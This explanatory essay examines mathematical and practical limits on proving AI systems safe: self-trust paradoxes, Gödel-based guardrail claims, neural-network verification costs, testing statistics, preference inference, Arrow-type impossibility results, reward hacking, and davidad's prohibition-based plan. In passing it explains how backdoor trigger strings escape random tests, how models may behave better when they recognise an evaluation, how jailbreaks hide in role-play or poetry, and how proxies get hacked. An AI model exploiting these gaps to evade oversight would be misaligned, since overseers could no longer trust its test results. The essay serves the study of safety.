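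Garrabrant and colleagues call a system that meets this condition a logical inductor. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The probability it assigns to T having no proof of a contradiction of any length does not approach 1.

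The inductor also handles a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, such as a sentence that is true if and only if the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on day n. If the sentence's market price, which is the inductor's probability, were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy because the sentence would be true. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, they would sell because it would be false. The price therefore approaches 80 cents as n grows.

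The counterpart of □φ → φ is a theorem about the inductor's trust in its later beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If the inductor learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it already considers φ at least about 95% likely. This holds only when the threshold is slightly blurred. To see how a sharp threshold fails, suppose φ is the statement "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the inductor learns that its later probability will be 50% or more, then φ is false, and the inductor should give it a probability near zero rather than at least 50%.

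Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does answer the paradoxes, but it is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. They call it "ultimately impractical". Its properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they emerge, so a developer can't use them to determine how far to trust a successor at a particular time. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions.

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability). They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In their simplest theorem, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does and not on how it is built. This agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. For an agent that decides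 case by case, they first assume that its separate choices fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", and then look for weaker assumptions. They acknowledge that such theorems are far from giving practical advice. An agent covered by such a theorem would also keep its bad properties as reliably as its good ones.

### What an outsider can certify

Gödel's second theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but a stronger system may prove T consistent. The standard axioms of set theory, for instance, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An engineer who accepts that everything T proves is true can conclude that every action of the parent and its successor is safe, because each acts only when T proves the action safe. The same argument covers every later generation that keeps this rule and proof system. The designers could then explicitly permit the parent to build such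 successors without proving them safe itself.

The engineer's argument uses T plus the assumption that T's theorems are true, and this larger system can't prove its own consistency either. At some point people have to accept a system without such a proof. For arithmetic this is a small risk, since mathematicians have used Peano's axioms for over a century without finding a contradiction. But T also contains assumptions about sensors, valves and people, which are much more likely to be false. So are assumptions about software, as the bugs in Lean showed.

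### Gödel and guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests to an AI system. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". The theorem shows only that for any given checker, there is some truth it can't verify. Different checkers may miss different truths, so it doesn't follow that one prompt can defeat every guardrail, and no prompt can get past a filter that blocks them all.

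The proof shows that the checker can't verify some true statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. It doesn't show that every fixed set of rules lets some harmful prompt through. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement when n is a billion. A program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. That program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about 30 bits to write down, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. This contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

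A guardrail doesn't need to verify statements of this kind. If a policy forbids exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb", a text search enforces it perfectly on prompts of any length, even though Vassilev's theorem applies to this policy too.

Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one case of that proof, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so failing to verify it is not a flaw in the checker. Checking every possible prompt would work in principle, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do it.

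Vassilev makes the better argument against perfect guardrails, which is that language can be ambiguous and can disguise intent. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, academic cryptography or attack instructions, and the context may not make clear which. Attackers can also hide a request in role-play, poetry or pictures made of text characters. It is therefore very plausible that any fixed list of rules will miss something, but the evidence is empirical and doesn't prove it. Vassilev recommends searching for new attacks and updating the rules, since the new rules may block a prompt that got past the old ones.

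Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and has a similar gap. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Let P(x) mean that x, a record of an AI's input, output and policy, complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no fixed sound proof system can prove any statement of the form

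P(x) and K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. But the statement to be proved combines two claims, that a case x complies with the policy, P(x), and that x is above that level of complexity. The second claim is already unprovable on its own, and P(x) may still be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car must keep two metres from the vehicle ahead, a verifier can check the recorded distance no matter how complicated the rest of the scene is.

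Hasan recommends that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each output. This would spare the verifier the search for a proof, but it wouldn't help if P(x) really had no proof in the verifier's system.

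## How far can checking and testing go before cost stops them?

Automatic tools can prove how a small neural network behaves over a range of inputs, and can prove narrower facts about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. They can still prove little about large language models. Developers can test a system of any size, but showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests, which soon becomes too expensive for a system that will be used a billion times.

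### Why exact checking is expensive

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from verifying it. Verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

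Consider a network with one input, x, and two such units, whose output is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 5 when x is between −4 and 4. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the network outputs x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the network outputs −x. In both cases the output is at most 4, so it never exceeds 5.

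Exact verification determines whether any input makes a network violate its specification. Once we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check that case quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLU units, which gives up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The paper's algorithm still proved several properties, such as that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. It avoided checking every combination by ignoring many of the units and splitting into cases only where necessary.

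A faster method is to compute bounds. In the small example, each unit outputs between 0 and 4, so their sum is between 0 and 8. This takes hardly longer than running the network, and it is sound, but 8 is too loose to prove a limit of 5 because the method does not account for the fact that the two units never reach 4 together. If we split the range of x at zero and compute the bounds again, we get at most 4 on each side, which proves the limit. The best current tools combine bounds with splitting, but on some networks they still need exponentially many splits.

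Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, we have n conditions such as "a or b or not c", and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not c" is 1 − c, and a single ReLU unit is enough for "a or b or c":

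1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The sum over all n conditions is n exactly when every condition holds. A tool that could always determine quickly whether a network can output n could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had gaps, partly because a network's inputs can be any real numbers, not just 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network grows.

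### Transformers and very long inputs

Most large language models are transformers, in which each position in a text draws on information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each position draws on exactly one other at each step, and the transformer finally accepts or rejects the text. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that, in the worst case, the memory a verifier needs grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and this doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

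The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long count. If the text lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, the transformer can compare each number with the one before it and reject the text if it finds a mistake. Bergsträßer and colleagues extended this idea to construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 9, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰ symbols.

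If "accepts" stands for "misbehaves", such a transformer misbehaves only on texts too long for anyone to enter. Real models limit input length, and with a realistic limit, a text that causes misbehaviour is short enough to write down and check. The problem is then in NP again and no harder in principle than the one for ReLU networks, but it is still too hard for a method that must work on every transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

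### Are safe systems too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that safe and highly capable AI faces five separate mathematical barriers. One is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if we tolerate some error. Problems in coNP are the opposites of problems in NP. If "some input makes this network misbehave" is in NP, then "no input does" is in coNP. Yao's result is thus close to the older one about ReLU networks. It assumes an architecture that can produce any pattern of yes and no answers on a given number of inputs, and a verifier that must handle every such pattern. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Yao in support of a similar conclusion, but notes that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

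Yao also argues that as AI grows more capable, society will tolerate less error and verification will take exponentially more effort. It's plausible that society will tolerate less error, but the exponential growth in effort doesn't follow from a worst-case theorem, because developers can choose designs that are easier to verify.

Another of Yao's barriers is that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a policy picked at random has zero probability of being safe. Yao's reason is that some safety rules depend on facts about the world that are missing from the training data. Policies in a measure-zero set can still be easy to find, however. If we pick the valve program's threshold at random between 0 and 10 bar, the probability of getting exactly 8 is zero, but an engineer can type 8. Every threshold below 8 is also safe, and these make up 80% of the range, so whether the safe settings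 have measure zero can depend on whether the definition of safety leaves any margin. Real networks also store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a network of a given size has finitely many possible parameter settings, and a uniform random choice would give each one a positive probability.

Yao's "Enumeration Paradox" underlies all this. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach a network those rules we would need examples covering every context, and to produce these we would have to know the rules already. The argument does show that examples alone can't guarantee good behaviour in situations that none of them covers. But the claim that we must know the rules to produce the examples is too strong, because people can often recognise a bad answer without being able to state the general rule, which is why learning from examples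 works at all.

### What the tools can verify today

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied are now easy to verify. Verifying their 186 properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of thirteen tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per property.

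The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties on two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The difficulty depends more on the type of network, how the developers trained it and how large a range of inputs the property covers.

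These ranges are usually tiny. A typical property is that a classifier gives a particular photograph the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Training can make such properties easier to prove, but the results are still modest. One network in the competition, trained for this purpose, correctly labels 84% of test photographs from a standard set with ten categories. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For another 7% or so, it could neither prove nor disprove this within 1,000 seconds.

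The competition's language benchmark shows how far this is from verifying a chatbot. Its two networks have about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. Each reads 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from a sentence. The task is to prove that the network correctly classifies every point in a box around several rewordings of the sentence. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. These results don't cover the language model that computes the numbers, or anything a chatbot might reply.

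The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised Agate, an early prototype, for 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner had one. A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. That benchmark excludes most cases with counterexamples, so it might not expose a tool that wrongly approves everything. Rounding also causes errors, because many tools reason about exact numbers while real networks compute with rounded ones. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to supply a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists, so that users no longer have to trust the tool.

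### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier of AI alignment can have any two of the properties sound, complete and fast, but not all three. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal proves this trilemma with two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast, because of hardness results for ReLU networks and undecidability results for programs in general. The second is that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs.

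Agarwal illustrates the second theorem with a system that has one parameter, θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in this gap gets the same outputs from both systems, so to be sound it must reject both, including the aligned one.

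This reasoning assumes that the verifier only runs the system and looks at its outputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and is always right. Even a verifier restricted to outputs does well if it knows the specification, because it can try x = 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 if it is above, so the only aligned system it can't confirm is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n queries must wrongly reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but only by setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries.

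The same assumption undermines Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent. If every problem in NP had a fast algorithm, contrary to what most researchers expect, a verifier that reads a ReLU network's weights could quickly and correctly decide whether any input violates a linear specification, even with infinitely many inputs. That would remove the second barrier along with the first. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, because the first theorem is then enough to prove it. The second theorem remains correct about testing a system from the outside.

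Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs, 32 ReLU units and one output, trained to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A verifier then computed interval bounds, as in the example with 0 and 8 above, for ten boxes of increasing size inside this safe region. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but none that covered 64% or more. For the whole region, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts.

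However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. If its output falls below 0.5 anywhere in the safe region, the property is false there, and the verifier should not have certified the whole region. Agarwal doesn't establish whether the output falls that low. An exact check would be easy. The network has two inputs, so each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a laptop could find the lowest output almost at once. If the property holds, the experiment shows only that interval bounds on one large box are too loose. Splitting the box into smaller ones would tighten them.

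Splitting works well with two inputs but quickly takes too much computation with more. Halving the range of each input gives four boxes for this network, but 2^3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Tools for larger networks therefore have to split selectively, and they may run out of time.

### What clean tests show

Testing avoids all of this, because the tester only has to run the system. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test cases independently from the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use, and it passes every one. If the system fails at a rate p, the probability of such a clean record is

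(1 − p)^10,000.

This drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%, or about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the results support an upper limit of about 3/n on its error rate. Yao argues that a highly capable AI should have an error rate of at most one in a billion, which would take three billion tests without a failure. At one test a second, these would take 95 years, or five weeks with a thousand copies of the system running in parallel. That may be affordable if each test is a short answer that a program can grade, but not if each test is a day's work by an AI agent that an expert then has to review. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, they must start counting again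 because the retrained model is a new system.

The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than the question itself.

The calculation fails when the test cases differ from those in use. If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises at most tenfold, to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. For cases that never appear in the tests, testing puts no limit on the failure rate. If such cases make up 1% of use and the system fails on all of them, then even if it passed every test, it will fail ten million times in a billion uses.

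Attackers make this worse because they look for the cases that fail. Someone might train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular string of 20 random letters. Random tests would practically never include that string, but the person who chose it could use it every time. A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after being trained on texts about evaluation procedures. This suggests that familiarity with evaluations can inflate a model's score.

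Filters on a model's prompts and outputs may stop some failures that testing misses. However, Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Reading the model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal calculations. A good enough explanation could greatly reduce the computation needed for a proof. If researchers could prove that only a few hundred units affect a certain decision, a verifier could ignore the others, just as spare memory can be ignored in the valve proof. But this would require proving that the other units have no effect, which an explanation of most of the behaviour doesn't do.

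Interpretability findings often concern a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend them to all inputs within a small distance. One experiment tries to certify the next-word prediction of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at one distance, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the known errors but reduced the share certified to 40%.

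The apparent proof about GPT-2 depends on a factor of 2 always being enough, which has been tested but not proved. The test found no wrong certificates in 450 checks, which came from 150 different samples at three distances each. By the rule above, 150 independent samples with no errors still allow an error rate of up to about 2%.

Even without a proof, interpretability can support the assumptions behind a guarantee. The testing calculation, for instance, assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a monitor of the model's internal activity detects signs that the model has recognised a test, developers know not to rely on that result. If it detects none, they have some reason for confidence, but how much depends on how often the monitor misses such signs. They can measure that rate only on models they already know can recognise tests, and these may differ from the model they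 want to check.

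## Can what people want be stated precisely enough to prove anything about it?

People can state many prohibitions precisely, such as the 8-bar rule for the gas valve, but nobody has written a precise specification of everything people value. An AI can't work one out just by watching what people do, and no complete ranking of outcomes respects every principle that most people find plausible. The main reply is that preventing a catastrophe requires only a definition of what must not happen. Such a definition should be much easier to write, but a capable AI may find harms that the definition leaves out.

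### Inferring goals from behaviour

Developers could try to avoid writing a specification by having an AI infer people's goals from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The AI knows the person's whole policy and has to find the R and p that produced it.

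Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it is dry. At least three explanations fit:

- Anna is rational and has a goal. She gets 1 point for taking the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in dry weather, and 0 points otherwise. She picks the action with the most points.
- Anna is perversely irrational and has the opposite goal. She loses a point whenever she does either of these things, and she always picks the action with the fewest points.
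- Anna has no goal. Every action scores 0, and she would behave in the same way whatever the scores were.

An AI that tries to help Anna and accepts the second explanation will hide her umbrella when it rains. Observing her for longer can't correct the AI, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answers are also behaviour. More generally, any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a suitable planner.

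Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes R and p. Running the planner on the reward function produces Anna's policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy. The three above are barely longer, since each consists of the policy and a few lines of code. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

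This assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer than the three crude ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

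To choose between the explanations, the AI needs an assumption about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. A common one is that people usually pick the better action, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. This rules out the perverse Anna and makes the Anna without a goal very unlikely. But it misleads the AI when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always leaves a tax return until the last night would appear to prefer doing it then.

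Reading a person's thoughts would help show what they want, but it also requires an assumption about what each part of those thoughts represents. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she stays in. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. These goals are opposites in this hand, and her choice is rational either way. Her reasoning would reveal which goal she has, but only to someone who knows which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob.

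A proof that an AI serves people's inferred preferences must therefore state an assumption connecting behaviour to preferences. Even with the right preferences, "maximise Anna's score" is a risky specification. If she sometimes acts against her own interests, an AI can raise her score by taking decisions away from her.

### Combining the wishes of many people

An AI that knew everyone's preferences would still have to combine them. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

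- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting can violate the second condition. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

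Each way around the theorem gives something up. If the options are room temperatures and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people produces no such cycle, but assuming such preferences gives up the first condition. Ranking A above B only when everyone agrees gives up completeness. Awarding points for first, second and third place gives up the fourth condition, because moving C in someone's ranking can change the overall order of A and B. An AI could also ask people to score how strongly they feel and add up the scores, but this abandons Arrow's restriction to rankings and assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

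*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets Arrow's theorem aside partly because AI systems may be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The paper also attributes the theorem to the need to stop voters from lying, but Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone is honest. Lying is the subject of a separate theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.

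Eckersley is more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which apply even when comparing people is not difficult. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that an example can illustrate. In the example, each life has a welfare score, and any life with a score above 0 is worth living.

1. Start with a million people at 100. Assume that this population is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
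2. Raise the million to 101 and add a huge crowd of people at 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the crowd is large enough, this more equal population is at least as good.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is better still.

The last population must then be better than the first. But the first principle rules this out, because the people in the last population have lives barely worth living. So no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four principles.

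One reply is that today's AI makes only small decisions. This keeps all the principles but only postpones the problem, and Eckersley argues that software that allocates doctors' time already makes similar trade-offs between the length, quality and number of lives. A complete ranking learned from human feedback will still violate one of the principles somewhere. Developers could combine total and average welfare in one formula, but if the weight on total welfare has no upper limit, a large enough crowd at 3 will rank higher, which violates the first principle. Some philosophers accept that conclusion openly. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI while people disagree so much.

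Eckersley would instead give up completeness and let the AI treat some comparisons as unsettled. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay unsettled, because any three determine the fourth. Alternatively, the AI can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more.

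An AI with an incomplete ranking still has to act when it can't compare its options. It might do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, and Eckersley finds none of these ideal. A specification could require it never to choose an option ranked below another available one, but this rule doesn't determine what it should do when the ranking can't compare the options. Most specifications, however, don't need to rank populations. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this general type and found that some are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Whether such theorems make alignment as a whole impossible is a separate question.

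### Maximising a simplified objective

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI to earn a high reward. They rarely have a formula for what they really want, so they use a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy can never make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ such that

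J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

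This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 60% and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic with probability 50% and always cleans the kitchen. Under the second proxy, the first policy scores 0.6 and the other 0.5. Their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set contains all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions use really different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly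 optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because it still leaves room for such changes.

Finite sets of policies are an exception, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, such as the robot's eight ways of cleaning the house without randomness. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The frequencies of two policies always lie on one line, for example, and a proxy that prefers one of the two must either agree with a true preference between them or reverse it.

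The exception has limited practical use. The proof starts from the true reward function and gradually changes it until two policies tie. A designer who doesn't know the true reward function can't do this. The resulting proxy may also differ from the true reward function only in ranking those two policies equally.

A hackable proxy may never cause harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and give the example of a robot that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes. The proxy counts as hackable because this policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but a robot trained to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover it.

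*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition that compares the AI with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method yields a reward function that is not hackable in this sense. This guarantee can be valuable if the base policy is acceptable, but it doesn't ensure that more optimisation always helps.

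### Specifying only what must not happen

A prohibition has to cover every catastrophe, but it doesn't have to rank outcomes as people would. It may also forbid some harmless things, just as a sound verifier may reject some safe programs. David "davidad" Dalrymple based a proposal on this idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). Its "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that people can define a set of understandable features in a formal model of the world, each measuring some kind of harm, such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. The hypothesis also holds that keeping them near zero is feasible.

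Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report davidad's analogy that you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, a rule against killing people doesn't require a theory of the good life. *Safe AI and moral AI* also defends separating safety from morality, arguing that an AI with a substantial chance of causing serious harm is unsafe on anyone's view of morality.

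davidad would base the prohibitions on the boundaries of living things. Such a boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, a set of variables, such as the state of a person's skin and senses, through which everything outside the person affects what is inside. An AI forbidden to breach these boundaries could not use violence or release a pandemic. But *Safety First* quotes davidad as accepting that the rule probably wouldn't make an AI prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The rule is meant to give people time to work on the harder problem of specifying what they value.

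As further support, davidad points out that laws have reduced harm by defining more and more formally what counts as definitely bad. The comparison is encouraging, but a proof checker applies a specification exactly as written and can't interpret it, as a judge can with a law, when the wording doesn't fit the case.

### Gaps in a definition of harm

An 80-decibel limit doesn't protect anyone's hearing from a drug that damages the inner ear. The designers could add a rule about drugs, or define the harm as damage to the ear by any means, but then the world model would have to represent ears and everything that can damage them. In davidad's plan, as Kolly and Segerie describe it, language models would look for such gaps by searching for situations in which every rule holds but people are still unhappy. This should improve the rules, but like other testing, it can't show that no gaps remain.

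A contributor to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. A finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the valve's 8-bar limit does, so a set of rules isn't inadequate just because it is finite. It is harder to determine whether the rules cover the cases that a powerful AI would find.

One commenter on davidad's proposal warned that any system able to find a policy satisfying the theorem is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Suppose the definition of harm recognises 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. That would be excellent if the AI picked plans at random. But if harmful plans are the easiest way to achieve its goal, a search that discards every forbidden plan may well settle on one that the definition misses, even if the AI isn't malicious.

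Persuasion is especially hard to define as a harm. An AI can cause a disaster just by talking people into it, and a rule against this has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. That seems to require much of the knowledge about human values that the hypothesis was supposed to make unnecessary. Designers could instead allow the AI to produce only software or engineering designs, but this would forbid much useful advice.

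Giving the AI less time also reduces the danger. In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, the main policy might run for a week before people can restart everything, and the narrow agents under it for a minute. They report that davidad is optimistic about finding rules adequate for a few weeks, but warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

The designers also have to decide how much harm to allow and what baseline to compare it with. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes the current plans of a programme that davidad started at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. If a region has a 2% chance of a blackout this year, such a rule might let an AI that controls the grid raise that chance to at most 2.1%. The AI would satisfy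 the rule even if it failed to prevent a blackout that was going to happen anyway.

People may disagree about whether 2.1% is acceptable, so the problem of combining their preferences comes up again on a smaller scale. Ammann treats this as an open question for the programme and expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check. The Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, also requires people to define the harmful event whose probability it estimates.

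By July 2026 davidad had left ARIA. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he says he no longer expects countries to cooperate so that everyone uses AI safely, as the original plan assumed. He now puts more hope in training AI systems to be wise and in coalitions of well-aligned systems that can prove things to each other. This change of view weakens the claim that keeping every harm near zero is feasible, since a specification constrains only the systems whose developers adopt it. It doesn't refute the claim that people can define catastrophe well enough.

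## Is alignment as a whole unsolvable in principle?

Nobody has proved that it is. Some versions of the problem provably have no solution, but they ask for more than most people want from a safe AI, such as obedience to every conceivable order. The dispute is hard to follow because "alignment is solvable" can mean at least four things:

- Some possible AI system is aligned (existence).
- People can build one (construction).
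- People can have good grounds for saying that a particular system is aligned (recognition).
- An aligned system can stay aligned indefinitely, even as it learns, builds successors and changes the world around it (persistence).

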